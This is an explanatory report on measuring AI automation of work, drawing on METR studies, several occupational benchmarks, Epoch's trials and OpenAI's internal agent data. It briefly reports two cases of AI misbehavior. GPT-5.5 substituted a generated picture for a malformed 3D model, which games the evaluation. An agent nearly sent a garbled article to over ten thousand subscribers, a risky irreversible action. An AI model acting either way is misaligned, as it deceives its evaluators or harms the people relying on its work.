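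Freund and Mann estimated such effects for the US workforce. They grouped about 19,000 O*NET tasks into 38 kinds and had a language model estimate how much time each occupation spends on each kind. Only 2% of occupations spend more than half their time on a single kind of task, so automating one kind usually leaves at least half of an occupation's work.

Nobody observes workers' skill at each task directly, so Freund and Mann inferred it from wages and career choices in a long-running US survey. For example, software engineers mostly code, while economists code and write. If someone has done both jobs, their wage as an engineer shows how well they code. Once that is known, their wage as an economist shows how well they write.

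Freund and Mann then simulated language models taking over the most exposed tasks, which mostly involve processing information. Office workers who were especially good at those tasks lost their advantage, moved to other occupations and took large pay cuts. Those who were better with customers or at coordinating people stayed and earned more. The largest gains went to newcomers to these occupations, who had previously lacked the information-processing skills to do well in them.

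The average wage in the most exposed occupations rose, but largely because different people were doing the work. Comparing only average wages by occupation would miss the losses of those who left. Exposure scores miss these losses too, because they give every accountant the same number.

The survey followed people who were teenagers or young adults in 1979, so the skill estimates may not fit today's workers. Freund and Mann also hold the price of each occupation's output fixed. Their model therefore leaves out the price cuts and changes in demand that affect how many workers an employer keeps.

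## Controlled studies of software and research work

Economic models of automation need realistic figures for how often AI work is usable and how much time it saves. Software development is a good source of these figures because most of METR's horizon tasks come from software and related fields. Controlled studies of this work measure whether AI succeeds at a task or how much time it saves the person responsible, but neither result equals the amount of labor an employer no longer needs.

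Suppose a developer's 40-hour week includes ten one-hour coding tasks, and she delegates all ten to an agent. She can use its work without changes on four of them, a success rate of 40%. She spends 15 minutes per task instructing the agent and reviewing the result, and another 30 minutes repairing each of the six failures. The ten tasks take her 5.5 hours instead of 10, which saves 45% of the time. But the 4.5 hours she saves are only 11% of her week. A company with nine such developers could cut one job if the other eight can take over the ninth's work, or it could keep all nine and get more software.

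### Code that passes its tests

Most coding benchmarks score an agent's work with automated tests. A company that has to maintain the code for years also cares whether it is readable, documented and includes its own tests. METR's *Research Update* (2025) scored the same work both ways. It used 18 requests for fixes or new features from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, had needed 1.3 hours on average for each request. An agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of about an hour, attempted the same requests without seeing the tests.

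The agent's code passed all the tests in 38% of runs, though with so few tasks the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 57%. The researchers reviewed 15 runs by hand, each on a different request, and judged that all 15 needed substantial extra work before the projects could have accepted them.

| Defect | Runs that passed the tests (4) | Runs that failed the tests (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
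| Too few tests of its own | 100% | 91% |
| Missing or substandard documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 50% | 64% |

The most common defect was too few tests, which affected 14 of the 15 runs. Apart from defects in the core function, defects were about as common in code that passed as in code that failed, so an employer could learn little about them from the automated score.

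Every run had at least three of the five defects. Each defect might be easy to fix, but the projects accept only code that has none of them. If an agent avoided each defect 80% of the time, independently of the others, only 33% of its work would be acceptable. At 95%, the acceptable share would be 77%. Modest improvements in chores such as documentation could therefore raise the acceptance rate quickly.

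The researchers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make the agent's code acceptable. The average was 26 minutes for code that had passed the tests, which implies about 48 minutes for the rest. None of the work was acceptable, but a person starting from the agent's draft would have had a little over half of the original 1.3 hours of work left. The draft therefore saves time only if instructing the agent, waiting for it and reviewing its code take less than the 36-minute difference. These estimates are very rough, because the researchers compared the agent's code with the accepted version and did not ask the projects' own developers.

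Both projects are large and have stricter standards than many companies. METR also used a basic agent and spent only a few hours improving its instructions. The agent often made partial progress on documentation and tests, so its failures there could be declining as fast as its failures on core functionality, but with a delay.

### What maintainers accept

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR (2026) had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 code changes by five AI models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. The changes addressed 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark that uses automated tests to score fixes to real software. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

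The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how strictly they judged human work. To measure this strictness, METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68%. METR divided the AI acceptance rates by this figure, so a model with an acceptance rate of 34% scored 50%. On this scale, models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests.

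Some of the rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other parts of the program. Others worked, but the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons for rejection changed as models improved. Maintainers accepted little more of Claude Opus 4's work than of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of the newer model's rejected changes passed the tests and were poorly written, whereas the older model's had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on code quality. OpenAI's GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

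The horizon also depends on who or what judges the work. On this benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. For GPT-5, the figures were 39 minutes and 2 minutes. All four estimates are imprecise because the benchmark's tasks cover too narrow a range of lengths to fit the curve well, but the gap, which METR puts at roughly sevenfold for Claude Sonnet 4.5, is too large to dismiss. If horizons by the maintainers' standard also double every 3.6 months, agents will close a sevenfold gap in about ten months.

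They may not double that fast, but the evidence for this is weak. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, which would mean the gap was widening. However, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, well within the margin of error, when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release.

The comparison also put the AI models at a disadvantage. Human developers often revise their work before a project accepts it, and OpenAI notes that open-source changes often result from long exchanges between contributors and maintainers. The 47 human changes were the final versions from that process, while the AI models had one attempt and no feedback. Dividing by 68% corrects for maintainers' disagreement about finished work, but not for the AI models' lack of a chance to revise. METR therefore does not conclude that agents are incapable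 of acceptable work, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems.

In another respect, the study was lenient, because the maintainers ignored missing tests, the most common defect in the 2025 comparison. Automated tests can also be so strict that they reject valid solutions, as OpenAI warns. This seems to have mattered little here, since the maintainers found a valid solution among the failures on only 1 of the 27 issues they checked.

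How much a rejection matters to an employer depends on how much of a person's time the next attempt takes. A maintainer can point out verbose code in a minute and leave the agent to shorten it. If the agent has misunderstood the problem, someone may have to explain it again and review a new solution. The study gives no repair times, so a rejection rate of one half could mean a little extra work for people or a lot.

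### How much time developers save

A trial that times people with and without AI can account for all the time that using it takes, including prompting, waiting and fixing its output. Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026), in *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*, describe METR's 2025 trial, in which 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. With the tools of early 2025, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards they still believed that it had.

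The result surprised METR, partly because the best models of the time could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. The 2025 scoring comparison, which used tasks from two of the same projects, suggests one explanation. A developer who is 19% slower with AI takes 93 minutes on a task that takes 78 minutes by hand. She would be that slow if she spent 42 minutes repairing the agent's draft and 51 minutes instructing the agent, waiting and reviewing. The developers' familiarity with their own code probably also reduced what AI could add, whereas the human times behind METR's horizons come mostly from people new to the project.

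Those tools are nearly two years old, and the best models' horizons have since grown from about an hour to about a week, so the 19% figure is no guide to current tools. The developers' mistaken belief is still a reason to be careful with surveys in which workers estimate their own time savings.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up study that METR wrote up in February 2026. The new data suggest that more recent tools speed developers up materially. But METR could not reliably estimate the speedup, because developers had come to depend on AI. Some declined to take part, and others withheld tasks they expected AI to help with, since they might have had to do them without it.

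A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers leave out the tasks it speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI cuts five of them to 20 minutes each and the other five to 55 minutes each. AI saves 37.5% of her time across all ten, but if she submits only the five it barely helps with, the measured saving will be about 8%. METR therefore thinks the true speedup was larger than the raw data suggested.

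Many developers also ran several agents at once, which makes the time spent on each task hard to define. Suppose a developer supervises three agents for an hour, and they complete three tasks that would each have taken her an hour alone. Each task took an hour from start to finish but only 20 minutes of her attention. A study that measured start-to-finish time would find no saving, although she had tripled her output. A study could also overstate the saving if she recorded only the time she spent typing instructions and left out the time she spent returning to each task and remembering where it stood.

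Researchers can study records of people's work with AI, which avoids asking anyone to work without it. In one of METR's *Notes*, Amy Deng analyzed 5,305 transcripts of METR's technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set an upper limit on their productivity gains. This kind of analysis has to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. It also covers only the tasks people chose to give the agent, which are likely the ones where it helps most.

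### Why time saved can overstate value

Even a perfect record of time saved would not measure how much more valuable a person's output had become, because people switch to tasks that AI has made faster. Suppose AI lets a developer build a small internal tool in 1 hour instead of 10. Each tool is worth as much to her employer as 2 hours of her ordinary work, so she never built any by hand, but now she builds five a week. The record would count 45 hours saved each week, while the value of her output would rise by only as much as 5 extra hours of ordinary work.

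An employee uses AI to build five tools in 5 hours that would have taken her 50 hours by hand. Her records show 45 hours saved in a 40-hour week. But the tools are worth only 10 hours of her ordinary work, and she gave up 5 hours of that work to build them, so her employer gains the equivalent of 5 hours, or 12.5% of her week. The employer also can't cut 45 paid hours, because nobody was being paid to build those tools before.

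Measuring only her old tasks would instead understate the gain. If AI doesn't speed up any of them, a study of those tasks would find no gain, even though the new tools have value. The true gain usually lies between the two measurements. She gains at least the time AI saves on her old tasks, because she could have kept the same mix. But the tools are worth less to her than the time it would take to build them by hand, because she chose not to build them when each took 10 hours.

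Salman and colleagues likewise argue that large speed gains on the tasks a trial observes need not produce equally large gains in value. A trial will overstate the benefit if developers submit tasks they would never have done without AI, and understate it if they hold back the tasks that AI helps with most, as in METR's follow-up. Collecting more tasks in the same way would not fix either bias.

Counting output has a similar problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR argued that, on standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone had more than doubled what individual researchers could achieve. That is a large effect, but merging eight times as much code doesn't necessarily mean they achieved eight times as much.

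A simple model shows why the two numbers can differ so much. Suppose the value of extra code is inversely proportional to how much there already is, so that after output grows eightfold, a little more code is worth an eighth as much as at the start. Going from one unit of code to eight then adds ln(8), or about 2.1 units of value, instead of the 7 it would add at the original rate. The proportional gain in total output would be smaller still if code were only part of the researcher's work, but larger if better code also made the researcher's experiments more informative.

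### Research that calls for judgment

As AI makes code easier to produce, more of a project's value depends on deciding what to build and which experiments to run. METR has tested this judgment because it affects whether AI can automate AI research. In June 2026, METR gave Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task, and the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions on difficult software tasks. METR judged it unlikely that the model could fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

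METR (2026) evaluated a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and called it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, meaning tasks whose results a computer can check. The main evidence was the model's strong performance on a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, though it expressed some uncertainty.

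The speedrun gives an agent a clear score after each attempt, whereas choosing a research direction may give it no clear result for months. Expensive experiments create a similar difficulty even when their results are easy to score. An agent can try hundreds of versions of an experiment that takes minutes and keep the best, but if each run takes weeks on costly computers, it has to choose well before it sees any results. A model could therefore do very well at research with quick experiments and still need a person to choose the experiments when they are slow and expensive.

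For one judgment task in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America, summarizing reporting by MIT Technology Review, said METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. It also reported that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

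These two results are hard to reconcile. Both could be true if the more favorable one reflects a lower standard than METR would need to use a design in its own work, or if the harsher one came mostly from older models. Either way, the models seem to have improved considerably, but this might save researchers very little time if every design is still unusable. A weak design would save some time if it contained an idea worth developing, which a yes-or-no rating of usefulness would not capture.

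Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The test probably used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset of arguments rated for quality. I infer this from METR (2026), which had included LMCA among five tests of Claude Opus 5.5 in September. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) use LMCA as the main dataset in a set of three benchmarks for reasoning about questions that experiments can't readily settle. They want to know whether AI can help people plan for risks from AI, which often requires this kind of reasoning.

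Philosophy is an unusual test of office work, and a model that does badly at it might still choose the right software feature. A developer can release a feature and see whether customers use it, which is feedback a philosopher may never get. But the results fit a wider pattern. Newsroom America also reports OpenAI's finding that its models did worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original suite, though people disagree about why.

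One likely reason for the gap between test scores and human judgment is that training by trial and error needs a clear signal of success. Todd gave the same reason for a possible stall in progress. METR suggested in 2025 that language models might learn to assess documentation, readability and other qualities that tests miss. If their assessments are good enough to train on, the gap could shrink.

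It will be difficult to tell how fast that is happening. METR can score thousands of runs with automated tests, but experts have to read evaluation designs, and they may disagree or change their standards. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects that trends will remain difficult to establish for tasks that are hard to verify. An employer therefore can't use the 3.6-month doubling time to predict when an agent will be able to choose projects as well as the person who now does it.

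## Tests built from paid work in many occupations

Most paid work doesn't produce code that a computer can test, so results on software tasks are a weak guide to how well AI does other work. Several groups have therefore built tests from tasks that people in other occupations are paid to do. The best models match or beat professionals most of the time on some of these tests, but fail about four projects in five on others.

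### Thousands of written tasks

The research group MIT FutureTech ran the broadest of these tests. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) started with nearly 19,000 tasks from O*NET and used GPT-4 to select those on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time, 63% of the total. GPT-5 then turned these tasks into specific assignments of about 150 words. In a five-minute assignment, a waiter whose till has failed must write out three checks for a table of five. In a one-week assignment, a training specialist must design a nine-month program for future supervisors at a manufacturer with 1,200 employees.

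The researchers tested 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, limiting each answer to 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the work without edits. The results cover 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings.

The models produced work of at least minimal quality 60% of the time. Their work was at least as good as an average worker's 50% of the time, and better 27% of the time. The share of work that reached minimal quality ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the test covers only work that can be done in writing. It was 56% in business and financial operations, which includes accounting. Some failures were small but would have annoyed a customer. For example, one answer to the waiter's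 assignment charged $6 on each of two checks for a shared dish that cost $6 in total.

### Crashing waves and rising tides

The models did only slightly worse on longer tasks, with a success rate about 6.6 percentage points lower when a task took people ten times as long. Mertens and colleagues use this result to distinguish two ways automation could arrive. In a "crashing wave", success falls steeply with task length, so a better model suddenly succeeds at tasks that earlier models almost always failed. In a "rising tide", success barely falls with task length, and each new model does a little better on tasks of every length.

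The slope of the curve measures how much the log-odds of success fall when a task becomes ten times longer. Mertens and colleagues found a slope of 0.27 in their data and 1.08 in METR's original data. Suppose a model succeeds at a certain task half the time, and then its horizon grows tenfold. Its success rate on that task would rise to 75% with METR's slope, but only to 57% with the flatter one. With the flatter slope, workers would have more warning, but AI would be getting better at nearly all written tasks.

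Three possible explanations for the difference are weak. METR's suite includes tasks that take seconds, but leaving out the shortest ones lowered its slope only to 0.99. Errors in the reported task times would flatten the curve, but the typical error would have to be more than fivefold to explain the whole gap. Combining 41 models doesn't explain the flat curve either, because the curves for individual models are also flat.

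Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task matters more than its length. A software project may have many steps that all depend on each other, while a long report may have sections that succeed or fail independently. In half of the 22 job families they studied, success had no clear relationship with task length.

The 700-word limit may also have made long tasks look easier than they are. Someone who spends a week designing a training program would probably talk to managers and write far more than 700 words. If raters accepted a good outline as the finished program, the models got credit for a week's work they had not done. Mertens and colleagues argue that the limit would, if anything, have hurt the models on long tasks, and they note that 84% of answers were under 600 words. But the models may have written outlines because they were told to be brief.

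### A horizon of 100 hours or three seconds

The fitted curve for minimal quality is

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(T)

where T is the time the task takes a person, in minutes. With minutes, the formula gives 60% success at the median task length of 2.75 hours, which matches the average in the data. With hours, it would give 71%.

At 50% success, the log-odds are zero, so the horizon is 10^(1.02/0.27) minutes, or about 100 hours. At 80% success, the log-odds are 1.39, so the horizon is 10^((1.02 − 1.39)/0.27) minutes, or under three seconds. The 50% horizon is more than 100,000 times as long as the 80% horizon, whereas it would be about 19 times as long with the slope of METR's original data.

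The three-second figure means that the models as a group didn't reach 80% success at any task length in the test. It isn't a literal estimate, because only 1% of the tasks took less than about six minutes. The 100-hour figure is within the range of the data, but close to its upper end.

Mertens and colleagues also fitted a curve to only the best models of each period. For August 2025, it gives a 50% horizon of about 1,300 hours and an 80% horizon of two and a half minutes. METR's 50% estimate for GPT-5, released that month, was 3 hours 34 minutes. A horizon of 1,300 hours would mean that AI had an even chance of completing an eight-month project, but hardly any task in the data took longer than five days. A time horizon depends on the test as well as the model, so an employer can't apply a horizon measured on software tasks to office work, or the reverse.

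A horizon can also double quickly while success rates rise only a little. In this test, the best models' horizon doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months. It grew more than fortyfold between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, but success on tasks of an hour and a half rose only from about 60% to just over 70%. When success falls only slightly as tasks get longer, a small rise in success lengthens the horizon a lot, so Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates.

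One projection is that, if success keeps rising at the same pace, the best models will do most of these tasks to a minimal standard 88% to 97% of the time by 2030, and better than an average worker 78% to 91% of the time. It is meant as an upper bound, because growth in computing power may slow. An employer would still have to find the 3% to 12% of results that fall below the minimal standard.

The projection also covers only tasks screened for their suitability to AI. The instructions contained all the information the models needed, so they never had to open a file or ask a colleague. Workers rated the results by guessing what a manager would accept, and no company used them. If a rater overlooked a mistake that would later have cost a customer money, the result still counted as a success. The success rate in an actual office would probably be lower. But the newest model in the test is more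 than a year old, so today's best models would probably score well above 60%.

### Office documents and freelance projects

In OpenAI's GDPval, AI models produce finished documents that experts can compare with a professional's. According to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), OpenAI began with the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP, picked 44 occupations with a lot of digital work, and had experts write 30 tasks for each. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a quote for a customer.

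In the original study, GPT-5's work matched or beat the expert's 39% of the time. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of comparisons and tied another 14%. The newest models' progress is harder to judge. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test, but it compares AI models only with each other, so it doesn't show how often they would beat a professional. According to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, Claude Opus 5 led Claude Fable 5 by more than 100 Elo points on this version, which implies that it would win about 64% of their direct comparisons.

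Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* uses projects that clients had already paid for. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork and kept 240. One freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost about $630, but half took less than 11.5 hours and cost under $200. The developers excluded physical work, projects that take a long time to evaluate, and projects that require the freelancer to deal directly with the client.

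Three evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 6 of the 240 projects (2.5%). In October 2026, Scale Labs listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 51 projects (21.25%) and GPT-6 Astra at 50.

### Why the scores differ so much

In February 2026, the best models matched or beat professionals on 74% of GDPval tasks but only 4% of freelance projects. Both tests supply everything the task requires, so missing information doesn't explain the gap. Brand and Burnham thought one reason was that the freelance projects take people much longer. But in mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that models did at least as well on longer projects as on shorter ones. Models could not do some work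 that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. The freelance test's developers concluded that they could not fit a time horizon to it.

The type of output probably matters more. GDPval mostly asks for text, spreadsheets and slides, while the freelance projects are mostly videos, 3D models, designs and audio. Models are weaker at these media projects, and in the early tests they often had to use free substitutes for professional software such as Photoshop. Evaluators described 46% of the early failures as poor quality and 36% as incomplete, and 18% had technical faults such as corrupt or empty files.

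A whole project also fails if any one part is unacceptable, as in an O-ring model. An agent that does each part of a ten-part project acceptably 85% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only about 20% of such projects. A test that scored the parts separately would give the same agent 85%.

Careful inspection lowers the scores further. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to produce a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it. Its 3D model was malformed, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. A judge would discover this only by opening the 3D file. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that could open files and adjusted it until its scores for older AI models matched those of human evaluators. The AI judge then gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, while people gave it 6.3%. Raters who see only a written answer, as in the MIT study, might be too generous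 for similar reasons.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

| Test | Average human time | Judge | Earlier best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours | Experts | 39%, including ties (GPT-5 only, 2025) | 74%, including ties (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | AI with a list of criteria | 30% (February 2026) | 75.5% (September 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | Three evaluators | 2.5% (October 2025) | 21.25% (October 2026) |

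The best score on the freelance projects has risen more than eightfold in a year, but models still fail most of them. If the odds of success grew over the next year by the same factor as in the past year, the best model would complete about 74% of the projects. That may be too optimistic, because part of the first year's gain came from better conditions. The developers raised the time limit from one hour to 24, provided more software and added a second AI that criticizes the work until it accepts the work or the money runs out.

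They also raised the spending limit from $30 per project to $50, and to $150 for Claude Fable 5, which succeeded 15.8% of the time. If every attempt had used the full $150, the AI would have cost about $950 for each acceptable project, more than the average freelancer's fee. A client would also have to pay someone to find the acceptable projects. Cheaper models or higher success rates would quickly lower the cost. At 50% success, the same spending would come to $300 per acceptable project.

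Progress has been faster on APEX-Agents, which the company Mercor based on work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Each task comes with a large set of files, many of them irrelevant, so the agent has to find the information it needs. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* gives a top score of 75.5%, up from 30% in February. Mercor has revised the test since then, so some of the increase may come from the changes. The result still suggests that finding the right documents is becoming less of an obstacle than producing a professional video or 3D model.

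New tests keep appearing on which the best models do badly. In *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), the best model scored just 12% on work in 11 valuable fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading. But according to METR's January clarification, most benchmark developers, including METR, build tasks that models can't do yet but might in a year or two. A score of 12% therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 12% of the work in those fields.

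### What the work is worth

Even a strict test can mislead if it doesn't measure how well people do the same tasks. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at Baidu, a Chinese technology company, tested models from five Chinese companies on 100 office tasks, such as editing documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Their paper, *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, reports how long a junior worker took on each task and estimates the task's market price. On average, a task took 2.3 hours and was worth $6.86.

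The best model, GLM-5.2, scored 17.9 out of 100, compared with 27.8 for humans. The human score used the better of at least two people's attempts at each task, yet 29% of these better attempts scored zero, because a file had to pass every check of basic usability to get any points. Employers still pay junior workers for this kind of work, so a low score doesn't prove that a model is useless to employers.

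GLM-5.2 cost $1.48 per task, a saving of $5.38, which would pay for about 1.8 hours of a junior worker's time at the same rate. Delegation would therefore save money if a worker could check the file and bring it up to the usual standard in less time than that, compared with the original 2.3 hours. Zhou and colleagues didn't measure how long repairs took. In the US, where the same labor costs far more, the AI's fee would matter less, but repair time would matter almost as much.

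The price labels also change which model looks best. Qwen3.7-Plus had a slightly lower average score than GLM-5.2 but did better on tasks that took people longer or were worth more, which an employer comparing only average scores would have missed. Qwen3.7-Plus also cost only $0.22 per task. The task prices are rough, since experts estimated about 80% of them.

Scores for both people and models fell as tasks took longer, unlike in the freelance projects. This might be because Zhou and colleagues tested a narrower range of work, in which longer tasks mostly involve more of the same kind of editing.

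### Horizons in different kinds of work

METR also compared horizons across fields in 2025. They were about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, in which an agent reads a screen and operates a mouse and keyboard. This was partly because models often misread the screen. In physical work, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee.

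If the same ratio held today, a model with a 40-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 24 minutes to an hour for work done through a screen. That would seriously limit its use to an accountant whose bookkeeping program can't exchange data with an AI directly. But horizons for computer use were growing about as fast as those for software. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, closing a gap of 40 to 100 times takes 19 to 24 months.

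The ratio may well have changed since 2025. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the best yet at using computers and browsers, but that ranking doesn't show how long a task it can complete. Zhou and colleagues have some newer evidence from a weaker model, Kimi K2.6. On their office tasks, an agent that could use only the screen scored 0.8, while one that could only edit the files with code scored 14.4. On an older set of office tasks, the screen-only agent scored higher, 69 to 56. Screen work may therefore go wrong mainly when the task is long enough for small errors to accumulate.

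An employer can often avoid the problem by giving the agent direct access to the files. On Zhou and colleagues' tasks, an agent that could use both the screen and code scored 13.8, slightly less than an agent that used only code. If companies replace old programs with ones that AI can operate through code, visual computer use will stop being a bottleneck for many jobs, even if models don't get much better at it.

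### Testing AI on an actual job

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), Anson Ho argued that benchmarks like GDPval are poor leading indicators of job automation. Models had matched experts on GDPval within months, but their economic effects were still muted. Ho blamed the need to run benchmarks quickly and often, which restricts them to clean tasks with a definite end. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index use human judges, so the objection to automatic scoring doesn't apply to them. But they provide tidy instructions and all the necessary files, and the agent never has to discuss the requirements with a client.

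Ho proposed that people in many occupations pick tasks they regularly do, test AI on them, and repeat the test as models improve. They would judge the AI by whether they would use the result. Ho tried this with three tasks from work at Epoch, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each.

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | Working site, but wrong predictions and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
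| Write an article from supplied data | So many small errors that Ho would rather start again | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | Main text copied to one site, but with invented footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the article and received about forty comments over two rounds, but new problems appeared as it fixed the old ones. Moving an article takes Ho about two hours of tedious work. An agent attempting it hovered the cursor over the button that would have sent the garbled version to more than ten thousand subscribers. That risk alone might lead an employer to keep a person on such a task.

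Ho's forecast for the website now looks too slow. It relied partly on the expectation that horizons would reach about one day by the end of 2026, and the best models have since reached about a week. Ho had no such trend for writing, so the forecast for the article was mostly a guess.

Epoch has since extended the trial to more of its work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 65%. The score is the share of criteria they satisfied, so it doesn't show how many tasks they finished to a usable standard. Hong tested their successors in November, and they still fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee.

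These trials include work that other tests leave out, such as gathering context and using several programs. But they cover only one small research institute, and its own staff set the standard for acceptable work. An accounting firm would learn more by running a similar trial on its own month-end close, which would also show how much time its staff spent correcting the AI's work.

An AI that passed every task in such a trial still might not be able to replace the worker. Epoch's staff used to prepare for podcast interviews mostly by writing questions in advance. If AI wrote better questions, they would focus on understanding the guest's answers and asking good follow-up questions during the recording. Ho expects new bottlenecks of this kind to keep appearing for some years, and so distrusts forecasts that reduce a job to one task and predict when AI will be able to do it. Ho also expects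 AI to overcome all of these bottlenecks eventually.

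## Records of AI use inside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

Ho tried a few tasks at one small research institute. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have far larger records of what happens when their own staff give work to agents, and all three published figures from those records in autumn 2026.

These companies are a favorable place to test whether agents can do real work, because their staff build the agents, can often use new models before the public, and do mostly digital work. Slow adoption is hardly an obstacle there. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that nearly everyone at OpenAI used Codex, the company's coding agent, while use elsewhere was lower and more uneven. The median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role 13 times as much. Constantin (2026),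 in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, cautioned that all these figures came from OpenAI itself.

AI research is probably more difficult than most office work, so an agent that fails at half of its research tasks might do much better at closing an accountant's books.

### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

OpenAI described its research staff's use of agents in two reports, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published on 6 September, and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November. The November report estimates how often agents finished the tasks researchers gave them without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives these results:

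| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

How much labor this saves depends on how long failures take to fix. Suppose a researcher delegates a three-hour task, spends half an hour instructing the agent and checking its work, and redoes the task from scratch if the agent fails. On average, she saves 6% of her time at the March success rate and 29% at the October rate. If she can fix a failure with half an hour of guidance, she saves 70% at the March rate and 74% at the October rate, so doubling the success rate makes little difference.

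Many of the tasks that agents couldn't finish alone succeeded with some human help. OpenAI's September report found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. The agents' success rate with help was therefore more than double their rate without it.

In the September report, OpenAI also said it had built an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction, so it can do this even if it completes only 35% of shorter tasks alone.

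EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users).

### How OpenAI judged success

In the September report, an AI agent classified each task as a success or a failure, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the agent could judge only 50 of 100 tasks and found 23 successes, the reported rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 23% to 73%. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison. The human times are also estimates, since nobody did the same tasks by hand.

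The figures are also hard to interpret because researchers choose what to delegate, and their choices changed during the year. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI warned that the figures don't isolate changes in the agents' ability. Suppose researchers delegated only inference code in March, and agents succeeded at 25% of those tasks. If by October 39% of delegated tasks were monitoring, with a 79% success rate, and the rest were still inference code, the average would rise from 25% to 46% even if the agents had not improved.

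The real shift can't have been that extreme, because researchers delegate many other kinds of work. But OpenAI did single out monitoring as one of the uses that grew notably between January and August. Researchers also delegated more long and high-level tasks, which would have lowered the success rate if those tasks were harder than others of the same estimated length. The changing mix of tasks could therefore have exaggerated the improvement or hidden part of it.

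### What researchers spend and what they would give up

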